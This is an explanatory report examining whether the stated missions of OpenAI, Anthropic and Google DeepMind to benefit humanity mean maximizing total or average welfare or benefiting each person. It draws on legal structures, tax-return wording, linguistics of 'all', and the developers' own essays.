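# Aggregate-welfare readings of AI developers' missions to benefit humanity

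## What do AI developers promise humanity, and what is an aggregate reading of the promise?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), each say that their purpose is to benefit humanity. Their statements of purpose don't specify what counts as a benefit or how anyone would check that humanity had received it. An aggregate reading takes the promise to be about humanity's total or average welfare, so a developer keeps the promise by making that total or average as large as it can. Either figure can rise while some people become worse off, so this reading may not fit OpenAI's promise to benefit "all" of humanity.

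### The three promises and whom they bind

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *About* page describes AGI more loosely as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the organisation rephrased an earlier mission to reach the present wording, which it has kept since. In June, OpenAI (2026) opened a public policy agenda with the mission sentence, which also appears at the top of the website of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the head of the organisation.

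In its charter, OpenAI commits to using any influence it gets over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity; a fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that benefit. The promise is therefore about how things turn out for humanity, whoever builds the technology, which is partly why a measure of outcomes such as total welfare looks like a natural fit.

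In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would control a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and that both would share this mission. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company that pledges in law to pursue a stated public good alongside returns for its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure* page, OpenAI Group, unlike a conventional corporation, must advance its stated mission and consider the broader interests of everyone with a stake in it.

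The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, under which the state did not object to the new structure, contains most of the details. The Foundation's directors owe duties to the mission and to the nonprofit's public beneficiaries. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to amend its mission, and the Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before consenting. The company must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission.

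Under Delaware law, the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit. A charity's beneficiaries are usually a limited group, such as a hospital's patients, but Delaware News (2025), the state government's news service, identified OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

These rules give the mission's wording some practical effect. Suppose the company's directors have to decide whether to release a model that would help a great many people slightly and put a few in serious danger. On a safety question they may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' interests. What they ought to do therefore depends on what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which the memorandum does not define. It also provides no measure for the yearly report on progress. *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*, a piece in Tech Policy Press, urged OpenAI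 to use the company's charter to explain in more detail what benefiting all of humanity means. Under the memorandum, the mission stayed the same through the restructuring.

Anthropic's promise is in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that founds a company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its sale of shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* states the purpose in the same words. The wording doesn't include "all", but it does include "long-term", so people who are not yet born presumably count.

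The promise binds Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, though its board must balance the purpose against the interests of stockholders and of others whom the company's conduct materially affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. But all seven co-founders together with a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

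In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) reported that experts say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Public benefit has no accounting rules like those for profit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit.

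Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, states its mission the most plainly of the three. *Finding humour in AI*, a page on its website, gives the mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In a longer description of itself, Google DeepMind writes that it is "working to ensure AI benefits everyone" and that its technologies could improve billions of people's lives. These claims differ, since billions of people can gain without everyone gaining.

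Google DeepMind's mission statement is probably not legally binding. The laboratory belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation rather than a public benefit corporation, and the public can only complain if it departs from the mission on its website. Google featured its motto at the time, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its 2004 investor prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the motto had no legal force.

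### From benefit to welfare

To benefit people is to improve their welfare, or how well their lives go for them, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Welfare is also called "well-being", the word Anthropic uses on its home page, *AI research and products that put safety at the frontier*, where it describes itself as building AI "to serve humanity's long-term well-being".

The last three words of the definition, "for that person", limit what counts as welfare. A novelist's misery may improve her books, and so her readers' lives, without making her own life go any better for her. Income and health usually raise welfare but are not the same thing as welfare, and neither is power over one's own life. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI gives as its core belief that AI "should maximize human empowerment". That has the form of an aggregate aim,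 but it would maximize empowerment rather than welfare, and a person can gain control over her life and still have it go badly.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think it is pleasure, some think it is getting what one wants, and others think goods such as friendship or knowledge improve a life whether or not the person wants them. The dispute over the readings below arises whichever of these views one accepts.

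Total welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, and average welfare is that sum divided by the number of people. If there are *n* people, with welfare *w₁*, *w₂* and so on up to *wₙ*, then

total = *w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*

average = total ÷ *n*

As long as the number of people, *n*, stays the same, it makes no difference whether a developer tries to maximize total or average welfare, because whatever raises one raises the other. The two goals can conflict when a policy changes *n*.

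Two readings of the missions are now easy to state:

- On the aggregate reading, a developer fulfils its mission when it raises human welfare, summed or averaged over people, as far as possible.
- On the each-person reading, a developer fulfils its mission only if it makes every individual human better off.

The aggregate and each-person readings differ in form as well as content. Under the aggregate reading, the developer should rank the available options and choose the top one. Under the each-person reading, each option either passes or fails a test, and several options may pass, or none. This test is also strict. If AGI made everyone on Earth richer and healthier except for one village, where life carried on exactly as before, the developer would have failed the test even though nobody was worse off.

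The readings also require different information. To apply the each-person reading, one only needs to know whether each person's life goes better or worse than it would have otherwise. To apply the aggregate reading, one also needs to know by how much, on a scale that is the same for everyone, so that a gain of five units to one person can offset a loss of five units to another. The example that follows assumes such a scale.

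### Ten people and two policies

Suppose humanity consists of ten people, each of whom would have a welfare of 25 if an AI developer did nothing. The developer can instead carry out one of two policies. Under policy A, nine people gain 5 each and the tenth loses 20. Under policy B, all ten gain 2 each.

| | Neither policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each of the first nine people | 25 | 30 | 27 |
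| Welfare of the tenth person | 25 | 5 | 27 |
| Total welfare | 250 | 275 | 270 |
| Average welfare | 25 | 27.5 | 27 |

Policy A adds 45 units of welfare and takes away 20, raising the total by 25 and the average by 2.5. Policy B raises the total by 20 and the average by 2. On the aggregate reading, a developer should therefore choose A, and choosing B would fall short of the mission by 5 units. On the each-person reading, only B is acceptable, because A leaves the tenth person with a fifth of the welfare she would have had.

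Each of the first nine people is 3 units better off under A than under B, a total gain of 27 units. The tenth is 22 units worse off, so A comes out ahead by 5. Nine people out of ten therefore have a real reason to want A, and a developer that chose it would not just be enriching itself or a handful of friends. On the each-person reading, those nine have to go without their 3 extra units for the sake of the tenth.

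Every gain or loss in the example is a difference from what would have happened otherwise, and people dispute what belongs in that comparison.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how the gains and losses from AI will fall. As estimates, they would be alarming, since one in ten of the world's roughly eight billion people is 800 million. The two readings don't always conflict. If the developer had a third policy under which all ten people gained 3, the total would rise by 30, so that policy would be best on the aggregate reading and acceptable on the each-person reading. The readings conflict when the option with the highest total makes somebody worse off.

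A defender of A could argue that the ten people have benefited as a group, and that "humanity" means people as a group. The tenth person could reply that she is as much a part of humanity as the other nine, and she has not benefited. OpenAI's legal arrangements give her reply some support, since she is among the beneficiaries whom Delaware's Attorney General represents. But the Attorney General could represent all of the beneficiaries and still accept a loss to one of them for the sake of the rest, so the legal arrangements do not settle the matter.

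Can a standard that approves A keep a promise made to all ten?

The standard is much older than the companies. Utilitarianism is the view in moral philosophy that the right choice is the one with the greatest sum of welfare. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, its best-known early defenders, developed it in England in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and both took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Later utilitarians have often defined welfare differently but still judge choices by its sum. In the example, a utilitarian and someone who holds the aggregate reading choose A for the same reason. But utilitarianism is a theory about what anybody ought to do, and many utilitarians count the welfare of animals, whereas the aggregate reading is a claim about what certain companies have promised to human beings. A person could therefore reject utilitarianism and still think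 that Anthropic's purpose is best understood as a matter of total human welfare. A utilitarian could also think that A is the right policy but that a developer who had promised to benefit all ten people would break its promise by choosing it.

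## What does the word "all" add to "humanity"?

Whether a developer would break its promise by choosing policy A depends partly on the exact words of the promise. Of the three developers, only OpenAI has "all" in its mission statement, and until 2025 it left the word out of the mission it reported to the US tax authority.

### OpenAI's wording since 2015

US nonprofits such as OpenAI's must describe their missions each year on a tax return called Form 990. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. He notes that the tax authority can use these descriptions to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

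| Tax year | Whom AI should benefit | Benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible"? |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | "humanity as a whole" | Yes |
| 2020 and 2021 | "humanity" | Yes |
| 2022 and 2023 | "humanity" ("safely") | Yes |
| 2024 | "all of humanity" | No |

Willison's dates match the returns. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, has the 2016 return, in which OpenAI aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". By the 2018 return, OpenAI had cut a sentence about sharing its plans openly but kept "as a whole". The 2021 return, on a similar site, Intellispect, no longer includes "most likely" and gives the mission as building AI that "benefits humanity".

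OpenAI added "all" to its mission line in the same tax return that dropped the aim of wide and even distribution. It signs each return most of a year after the tax year ends. It signed its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 in November 2021, the 2023 return in November 2024, and the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, after the nonprofit had renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation.

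Other documents used the word much earlier. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to "all of humanity". The same phrase appears in articles of incorporation that OpenAI amended in April 2020, as quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed an earlier restructuring plan. In its return for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as AI that "safely benefits humanity" and then described the year's work as steps towards AI that "benefits all humanity".

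In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But the founding announcement used the phrase "humanity as a whole", and the December 2015 certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a California charity, referred only to "the public". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI apparently thinks all these phrases refer to the same beneficiary.

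Willison and Gioino both focused on the removal of any mention of safety from the 2024 return, but the distribution clause matters more for an aggregate reading. Someone who wanted to spread benefits as widely and evenly as possible would prefer policy B, under which all ten people gain 2, to policy A, under which nine gain 5 and one loses 20. The clause didn't promise that everyone would gain, because "as possible" allows for people the benefits can't reach. But it did commit OpenAI to caring about how the gains are distributed as well as how large they are. The charter still has a heading about "broadly distributed benefits", though it doesn't mention evenness.

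### Groups and their members

Linguists distinguish predicates that describe a group as a whole from predicates that describe each member. "The students gathered in the hall" describes the group, since one student can't gather. "The students sneezed" means that each student sneezed. Some predicates allow both readings, so "the students lifted a piano" could mean that they lifted it together or that each student lifted one alone.

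Godehard Link proposed an influential analysis in 1983. In his account, "the students" stands for a single object, the sum of the individual students. A predicate can apply to that object directly or by way of each member. (Link's "sum" is a collection of people and involves no arithmetic.)

"Benefit" can also apply either to each member of a group or to the group as a whole. A new roof benefits a family by keeping each of them dry, whereas a merger can benefit a company even if half the staff lose their jobs. The grammar of "benefit humanity" doesn't settle which kind of benefit a developer means.

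"All" can be used with a predicate that applies to the group rather than to each member, as in "all the students gathered in the hall". In a 1987 paper on "all", David Dowty contrasted sentences like this with "all the students are numerous", which is bizarre however many students there are. He explained that gathering requires each student to turn up, whereas being numerous requires nothing of any particular student. With "all", every member has to do whatever the predicate requires of members.

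If benefiting humanity just meant raising its total welfare, no particular person would have to gain, so "benefits" would be like "are numerous", and "AGI benefits all of humanity" ought to sound bizarre. It doesn't, which suggests that people take "benefit" to involve the members somehow. This inference goes beyond what Dowty claimed, and it isn't decisive, because "all" also makes sense in "the total welfare of all of humanity", where it specifies whose welfare is counted.

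"Humanity" is a singular noun, and "all of" before a singular noun covers the parts of a thing, which may be large. All of Europe can be in recession without every European household becoming poorer. Lucas Champollion's theory of how predicates apply to parts allows for this by letting the size of the parts vary. If the parts of humanity are countries or occupations, AGI could benefit every part while leaving some individuals in each worse off. But people are the most obvious parts of humanity, and they are the ones who have welfare.

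### Why "all" leaves less room for exceptions

People often accept a sentence with a plain plural as true despite exceptions. *Interpreting plural predication* (Križ and Spector, 2020) gives the example "Mary read the books on the reading list", which people in some contexts judge true even if Mary didn't read all of them. Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistics, has a similar example in its entry on a 2016 paper by Manuel Križ, where "The professors smiled" can count as true even if one of them, Smith, didn't.

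Denying a sentence with a plain plural makes a stronger claim than one might expect. In *Musings on Homogeneity and Non-Maximality*, Križ gives the example of John, who read half of the books. "John read the books" isn't true, but neither is "John didn't read the books", which would mean that he read none. Linguists call this all-or-nothing pattern homogeneity. On Križ's view, "John read the books" is true if he read all of them, false if he read none, and neither if he read only some.

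Križ uses this gap to explain why people tolerate exceptions. According to the Linglib entry, he thinks speakers need only say what is "true enough for current purposes". If John skipped one book that nobody cares about, "John read the books" is true enough. Adding "all" removes the gap. "John read all the books" is false if he skipped one, so it can't count as true enough. Christine Brisson had earlier argued that "all" requires a good fit between the things a predicate applies to and the members of the group, which rules out the loose fit that allows exceptions.

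Križ and Emmanuel Chemla reported experimental evidence for a gap of this kind in 2015. *Homogeneity in (non)monotonic contexts* later compared three explanations of the all-or-nothing pattern: that listeners strengthen a weaker literal meaning, that they have a cognitive bias, or that there is a gap between true and false. The three explanations make the same predictions for simple sentences, so the experiment placed plurals inside more complicated ones, both positive and negative, where the predictions differ. The results favoured a version of the gap explanation. None of these experiments was about missions or promises, so applying them to OpenAI requires a further inference.

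That is a fairly small step, because singular nouns behave in much the same way. People call the European Union's flag blue despite its yellow stars, but "all of the flag is blue" is false. "Humanity" and "all of humanity" seem to differ in the same way. If so, under policy A "the developer benefited humanity" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, while "the developer benefited all of humanity" is false.

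However, not every loss is a tolerable exception under the plain wording that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use. An exception is tolerable when it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand, which depends on more than how rare it is. An economic historian comparing centuries might reasonably ignore the tenth person's loss of 20. But that loss matters to someone checking whether a developer has kept a promise to humanity, even though nine people out of ten have gained.

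### A test for contradiction

One way to find out whether a phrase allows for losers is to mention some losers straight afterwards and see whether the speaker has contradicted herself:

- AGI benefits humanity, but it leaves some people worse off.
- AGI benefits humanity as a whole, but it leaves some people worse off.
- AGI benefits all of humanity, but it leaves some people worse off.
- AGI benefits everyone, but it leaves some people worse off.

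The sentence with "humanity as a whole" is the most natural, and "as a whole" almost prepares the listener for the "but". The one with plain "humanity" is also fine, but the one with "everyone" is a contradiction. "All of humanity" seems much closer to "everyone" than to "humanity as a whole", though a speaker could make the sentence consistent by explaining that she meant every nation. These are judgments about how English sounds, and some readers may judge the third sentence more leniently.

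"Worse off" has to mean worse off overall. "AGI benefits all of humanity but harms some people" is easier to accept, because someone can be harmed in one way and still benefit overall. A vaccine might give a man a sore arm and save his life. Harm is consistent with the each-person reading if everyone who suffers it gets a benefit that outweighs it.

In OpenAI's mission, "all" applies to humanity and not to AGI, so OpenAI has not promised that every model, or every use of a model, will benefit everyone. A bookkeeper might lose her job to one AI system and later be saved by a drug that another helped discover. If she is better off overall than she would have been without AGI, her case doesn't break the promise, even though the first system made her worse off.

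By this test, policy A is compatible with the mission in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2019, at least if one ignores the distribution clause, but very hard to reconcile with the mission in the return for 2024. OpenAI may have seen the change as stylistic, but the new wording is a stronger commitment.

### Can a group benefit in its own right?

The defender of policy A who says that people have benefited as a group raises a question that the philosopher Eric Wiland used as the title of a paper, *What Is Group Well-Being?*

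On one view, a group's welfare is just the welfare of its members. Saying that a move to the coast was good for a family then summarises how it went for the parents and the children. On another view, some groups have a good of their own. A football club can have its best season in decades while its players are exhausted and miserable. A language community can flourish, with more speakers and better novels, without its members leading better lives than they would have in another language.

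It is hard to say what is good for humanity as a group, as distinct from what is good for individual people. If a group succeeds by achieving its aims, humanity's success is hard to define, because it has no governing body to set its aims and no obvious shared goal. But survival is plausibly part of humanity's good, and perhaps knowledge is too. Someone might think that discovering the age of the universe was good for humanity, whether or not it made anyone's life better.

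Neither answer is enough to give the defender of A an aggregate reading. If humanity's good is something other than its members' welfare, humanity could benefit while total welfare fell, and a developer trying to maximize the total would be pursuing the wrong thing. If humanity's good does consist in its members' welfare, the sum is only one of many ways to summarise it. Under policy A, the total rises from 250 to 275 and the median, the welfare of someone in the middle of the ranking, rises from 25 to 30, but the lowest welfare falls from 25 to 5. Whether the group has benefited depends on which of these figures represents it, and the word "humanity" doesn't settle that, so an aggregate reading needs a separate argument for using the sum.

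### What "all" might apply to

So far "all" has applied to the people who end up better off. A defender of the aggregate reading can apply it to something else. The three main options lead to different conclusions about the ten people.

"All" might apply to the people whose welfare counts. Policy A then passes, because the developer subtracted the tenth person's loss in full before deciding that the total was higher. But this reading is strained, because OpenAI promises that AGI *benefits* all of humanity, and counting a person's loss does not benefit that person. This report later considers whether counting everyone equally is enough to honour the promise.

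"All" might instead apply to the people who gain in prospect, meaning that their expected welfare rises when the developer makes its choice. Suppose that nobody knows in advance who the tenth person will be, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the one. Everyone then has a nine in ten chance of gaining 5 and a one in ten chance of losing 20:

0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5

Everyone gains 2.5 in prospect under A, compared with 2 under B, so A passes. This reading has some support in ordinary English, since people say that a fire brigade benefits everyone in a town, including those whose houses never catch fire. But A's result depends on nobody knowing who will lose. If the developer can already tell that the translator will lose, the translator doesn't gain even in prospect.

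Finally, "all" might apply to the people who gain in fact, which is the each-person reading. Policy A fails and B passes.

Taylor, announcing OpenAI's new structure, wrote of making intelligence "a tool that everyone can benefit from", which doesn't quite fit any of these. He was promising everyone the opportunity to benefit. A translator with free access to ChatGPT has that opportunity and may use it every day, but she could still be worse off overall if she has also lost most of her clients to it.

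### Should anyone take "all" literally?

No large project benefits literally everyone. A vaccination campaign that saves millions of lives will cause a serious reaction in a few people, and a new railway forces some people out of their homes. With about eight billion people alive, a technology as far-reaching as AGI would almost certainly leave at least one of them worse off. If OpenAI meant "all" literally, it made a promise it was almost sure to break. The principle of charity in philosophy is to interpret people, where possible, as saying something reasonable, so one should conclude that OpenAI meant something looser.

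The history of the wording supports this argument. For years, OpenAI switched between "humanity as a whole", "humanity" and "all of humanity", and maintained that its goal stayed the same. People also use "all" loosely in conversation, as when someone says all of London was in the park on Sunday.

*Not for Private Gain* points out that OpenAI's articles contrast benefiting all of humanity with "the private gain of any person". So "all" may be there only to exclude a small group of owners keeping the rewards, and have nothing to do with how gains and losses are distributed among the public. On this reading, Policy A would be acceptable, since it benefits nine people out of ten. But "humanity" would exclude the owners' private gain even without "all".

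The main reply to the argument from charity is that OpenAI chose its own words deliberately. It already had a phrase, "humanity as a whole", that allowed for some people losing out. It stopped using that phrase in its tax returns and eventually adopted one that sounds more generous. Courts often interpret an unclear term in a contract against the party that drafted it, for much the same reason. William Paley, an eighteenth-century English philosopher, thought that a promise binds in the sense the promiser believed the other person gave it. If OpenAI expected the public to hear "all of humanity" as including each of them, then on Paley's view it can't switch to a looser meaning when somebody loses out.

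A mission can also be an ideal. A charity can literally aim to end homelessness while expecting to fall short, since a few people will probably always be without a home. OpenAI could likewise mean "all" literally, although "ensure" is a strong verb for an ideal.

Even if charity requires a looser reading, it doesn't require the aggregate one. Someone who says that all of London was in the park means that a great many Londoners were there, not that the average Londoner was closer to the park than usual. The smallest loosening of "everyone gains" would be something like "almost everyone gains, and nobody loses very much". A developer could hope to keep that promise, and it would still rule out policy A, because A takes away four-fifths of the tenth person's welfare.

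## Do the developers themselves reason in totals and averages?

Developers reason in averages and majorities mainly when they argue that AI will turn out well, and are more likely to promise something to everyone when they describe what they intend to do. None of the three gives maximizing total or average welfare as its mission. An OpenAI employee came closest, but he was writing on his own behalf.

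### An OpenAI employee's list of objectives

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote a series of posts about how AI developers could plan to do good. He published them on his personal blog and on discussion forums, and they give his own view, not company policy. According to O'Keefe (2020), in *AI Benefits Post 2*, such plans have several objectives, and the "foremost is simply maximizing wellbeing". He listed four secondary goals:

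- Equality, meaning that benefits are distributed fairly and broadly.
- Autonomy, meaning respect for the choices of the people who receive the benefits.
- Democratization, meaning that decision-makers should consult democratic bodies or defer to them where possible.
- Modesty about predicting how a plan will affect something as complex as the world economy.

This is close to the aggregate reading but not identical. In the example of the ten people, policy A has the higher total wellbeing by 5 units, but policy B is more equal. O'Keefe gave no rule for settling conflicts between objectives, and he wrote in a footnote that he hadn't come close to solving the problem of pursuing several at once. If "foremost" means that wellbeing always takes priority, a developer following his list would choose A. If it means only that wellbeing gets the most weight, 5 extra units might not justify what happens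 to the tenth person.

In another footnote, to support the goal of equality, he cited the OpenAI charter's commitment to use AGI "for the benefit of all". This suggests he read "all" as guidance about distribution, which he ranked below the main objective.

One reader commented that equality sounded like just a consequence of diminishing returns, since extra resources help people less the more they already have. A developer that maximized wellbeing would then spread benefits widely anyway. O'Keefe agreed that this was important but gave further reasons. Many AI organisations had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of guidelines under which AI should benefit as many people as possible, and he thought they needed to follow through if they wanted to be trusted. He also mentioned that people value equality, and that giving rich countries nothing might provoke their governments. These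 reasons are all practical, and someone who cared only about total welfare could accept them all.

He liked the idea of maximizing quality-adjusted life years, a measure from health economics in which one unit is a year of life in full health. But he thought it "suboptimal" for a very powerful AI developer to impose that aim on the world unilaterally. Someone can think that the highest total is the best outcome and still deny that a company has the authority to choose it for everyone.

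### Averages and majorities in OpenAI's essays

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses several standards of benefit in his April essay *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He predicts that "most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today". He believes that AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole" and that good decisions now "can help maximize the good". He also wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life", and he expects people with access to AI to "massively improve quality-of-life for everyone".

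The prediction about most people concerns a majority, not a total or an average. If nine people each gained 1 unit of welfare and a tenth lost 20, most people would be better off, but total welfare would fall by 11 units.

"On the whole" is closer to the aggregate reading, because it means that the gains outweigh the losses. But the aggregate reading requires the largest net gain available, and even a huge net gain may not be the largest.

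"Everyone can have an excellent life" sets a level that each person should be able to reach, which philosophers call a sufficientarian standard. It also differs from the each-person reading, because someone with a superb life could lose a good deal and still meet the standard, while someone in misery could benefit enormously without coming close to it. Altman's claim about improving quality of life for everyone is his only one that matches the each-person reading, and he offers it as a belief about what people will do with AI.

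In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more historical argument. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America in the 1920s. By the end of the century, they write, the average lifespan had increased by about 23 years and average income, after inflation, by about 50%. They credit electrification and related technology with a good part of this. (The income figure looks much too low. On standard estimates, US output per person grew about fivefold between 1920 and 2000, which would only help their case.)

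Nobody can list what electricity did for each of several hundred million people, so it is reasonable to use averages as evidence. Doing so doesn't commit anyone to using them as the goal. But averages hide large differences between people. Much of the rise in lifespan came from fewer deaths in infancy and childhood, so some people gained decades and others very little.

Altman and Pachocki acknowledge that many of electricity's benefits "reached people unevenly". They treat the unevenness as a stage that ended as access spread, though it lasted a lifetime for people who died before the power lines arrived. Someone who cared only about the average wouldn't need to mention the unevenness, so the admission counts slightly against the view that they reason only in totals and averages. It is also compatible with the each-person reading, which allows some people to gain much more than others. But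 the admission doesn't cover losses. The essay lists preserving food with ice among the limits of life before electricity, but doesn't mention the people who cut and delivered the ice, many of whom lost their trade to the refrigerator.

The essay's last sentence is harder to reconcile with "all". Altman and Pachocki write that OpenAI will achieve its mission if AI becomes a foundation for, among other things, "economic opportunity for the many". They don't explain how opportunity would lead to benefit, or how benefiting many people would amount to benefiting all. "The many" could charitably be read as everyone outside a small elite, since their main worry in the essay is that a few companies or governments will hold most of the power. Even taken at face value, the phrase is about how many people gain, not how much they gain, so it doesn't amount to an aggregate reading.

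The claims in the two essays give different results for policies A and B. The table assumes that a life with a welfare of 26 or more is excellent.

| Claim | What has to happen | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people live better lives | More than half gain | Passes | Passes |
| AI is beneficial "on the whole" | Gains outweigh losses | Passes | Passes |
| Average lifespan or income rises, as with electricity | The average rises | Passes | Passes |
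| "Everyone can have an excellent life" | Everyone can reach 26 | Fails | Passes |
| Quality of life improves for everyone | Each person gains | Fails | Passes |

On the aggregate reading, A is better than B, but none of these claims implies that. The ones that sound most aggregate set a standard that both policies meet, so a developer could make them sincerely and still choose B for the tenth person's sake. Altman's remark about maximizing the good comes closer to implying that A is better, but he doesn't define "the good", which could include fairness.

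### What OpenAI promises everyone

Altman and Pachocki also set out three goals that OpenAI is pursuing now: building an automated AI researcher; speeding up economic growth, with everyone having the opportunity for "a meaningful share" of the prosperity; and giving "everyone on Earth a personal AGI".

OpenAI's goal of a personal AGI for everyone is hard to derive from an aggregate aim. The last few million people to get one would probably be the most expensive to reach, because they have no reliable electricity or their government blocks the service. A developer that wanted the highest total would serve them only if the same money couldn't do more good elsewhere. That might well be the case, since very poor people may have the most to gain, but OpenAI has stated the goal without any such condition.

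However, a person could have a personal AGI and still be no better off, as with the translator who uses ChatGPT every day and has lost most of her clients. OpenAI has recognised a version of this problem. In an April 2026 policy paper, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, it warned that economic gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", even as the technology became more widely used.

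In November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said they would "rather never build superintelligence" (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) than surrender humanity's control over its own future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Suppose a superintelligence could run the world's hospitals and economies far better than people do, but only if nobody could overrule it, and that building it would raise total welfare more than anything else a developer could do. On the aggregate reading, the developer should build it. Altman and Brockman say they wouldn't. Perhaps they think losing control would always lower welfare in the end, in which case refusing is a cautious way of pursuing the highest total. But OpenAI makes keeping people in control part of its "core belief", which suggests that the company values control for more than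 its effects on welfare.

This limit does little to protect the tenth person. It protects humanity's control over its future, and humanity could keep that control while carrying out policy A. OpenAI had also sounded less firm about power in April, when Altman said he could imagine periods when the company would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". Resilience here means society's ability to withstand and recover from disruption by AI.

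OpenAI's leaders also share O'Keefe's reservation about who decides. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes and on egalitarian principles, not by AI laboratories alone. Constantin reports that in the November essay, Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. A developer that cared only about total welfare would hand over such decisions only when it expected voters to produce a higher total than it could.

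### Weighing at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In a 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind says that the benefits of AGI outweigh its risks. Doctors make the same comparison when they recommend a drug, but the benefits and risks of a drug usually fall on one patient, who can decide whether to accept them. With AGI, one person may get the benefit and another the harm. Saying that the benefits outweigh the risks for humanity therefore requires weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, at least roughly.

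That is aggregate reasoning, but it doesn't fully commit the developer to the aggregate reading, because Policy B also passes, with no losses. The paper is also about technical safety and focuses on harms large enough to damage humanity significantly, so it would be unfair to read a whole theory of Google DeepMind's mission into the comparison.

The law requires Anthropic's board to balance the company's public benefit purpose against other interests. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" separately from both the stockholders' interests and the benefit of humanity.

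Nearly all the affected people belong to humanity, so if benefiting humanity already meant benefiting each person, there would be little need to mention them separately. Lawyers usually assume that every phrase in a legal text adds something to its meaning. Here, that assumption suggests that Anthropic could advance the long-term benefit of humanity while damaging the interests of particular people. The purpose would then concern humanity at large, and the board would have to consider the tenth person's interests in addition to it.

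But this list comes from Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations and applies to all of them, including the eyewear company Warby Parker. For most such companies the separate mention makes sense, since a company whose stated public benefit is better eyesight also affects factory workers and neighbours whom that purpose leaves out. The overlap arises because Anthropic chose a purpose that covers all of humanity, so the wording is weak evidence of how its founders understood "benefit".

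Balancing also differs from adding up welfare. The statute sets no weights or common unit, and it lets the board consider stockholders' returns as a separate interest, whereas a sum of welfare counts a stockholder only as one more person. The tenth person might do worse under balancing than under the aggregate reading, because her loss could be outweighed by profit as well as by other people's welfare. She also couldn't sue over it under Delaware law, since only stockholders with a large enough holding can enforce the duty to balance.

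Under the constitution Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in January 2026, Claude should usually weigh costs against benefits, considering how severe a harm would be and how many people it would affect. But it must also observe a few "hard constraints", such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, regardless of the benefits of breaking them. Altman and Brockman's position on control has the same structure. In both cases the limits are mostly meant to prevent catastrophes, so a serious but non-catastrophic loss to one person in ten would still be weighed against the benefits. The constitution applies to Claude's conduct and not the company's, but it shows that Anthropic doesn't regard cost-benefit reasoning as sufficient for every decision.

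### Can outsiders tell whether humanity has benefited?

In 2025 OpenAI asked a group of outside advisers how its nonprofit should use its resources. The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations over three months. In their covering letter, the commissioners reported enthusiasm for the mission but also "understandable questions" about how to carry it out in a world where "'all' too often ends up meaning 'some'". The phrase shows that people whom OpenAI chose to advise it took "all" as a promise about who gets the benefits. It isn't evidence of what humanity thinks, because it is the commissioners' own summary and all the institutions they counted represent Americans.

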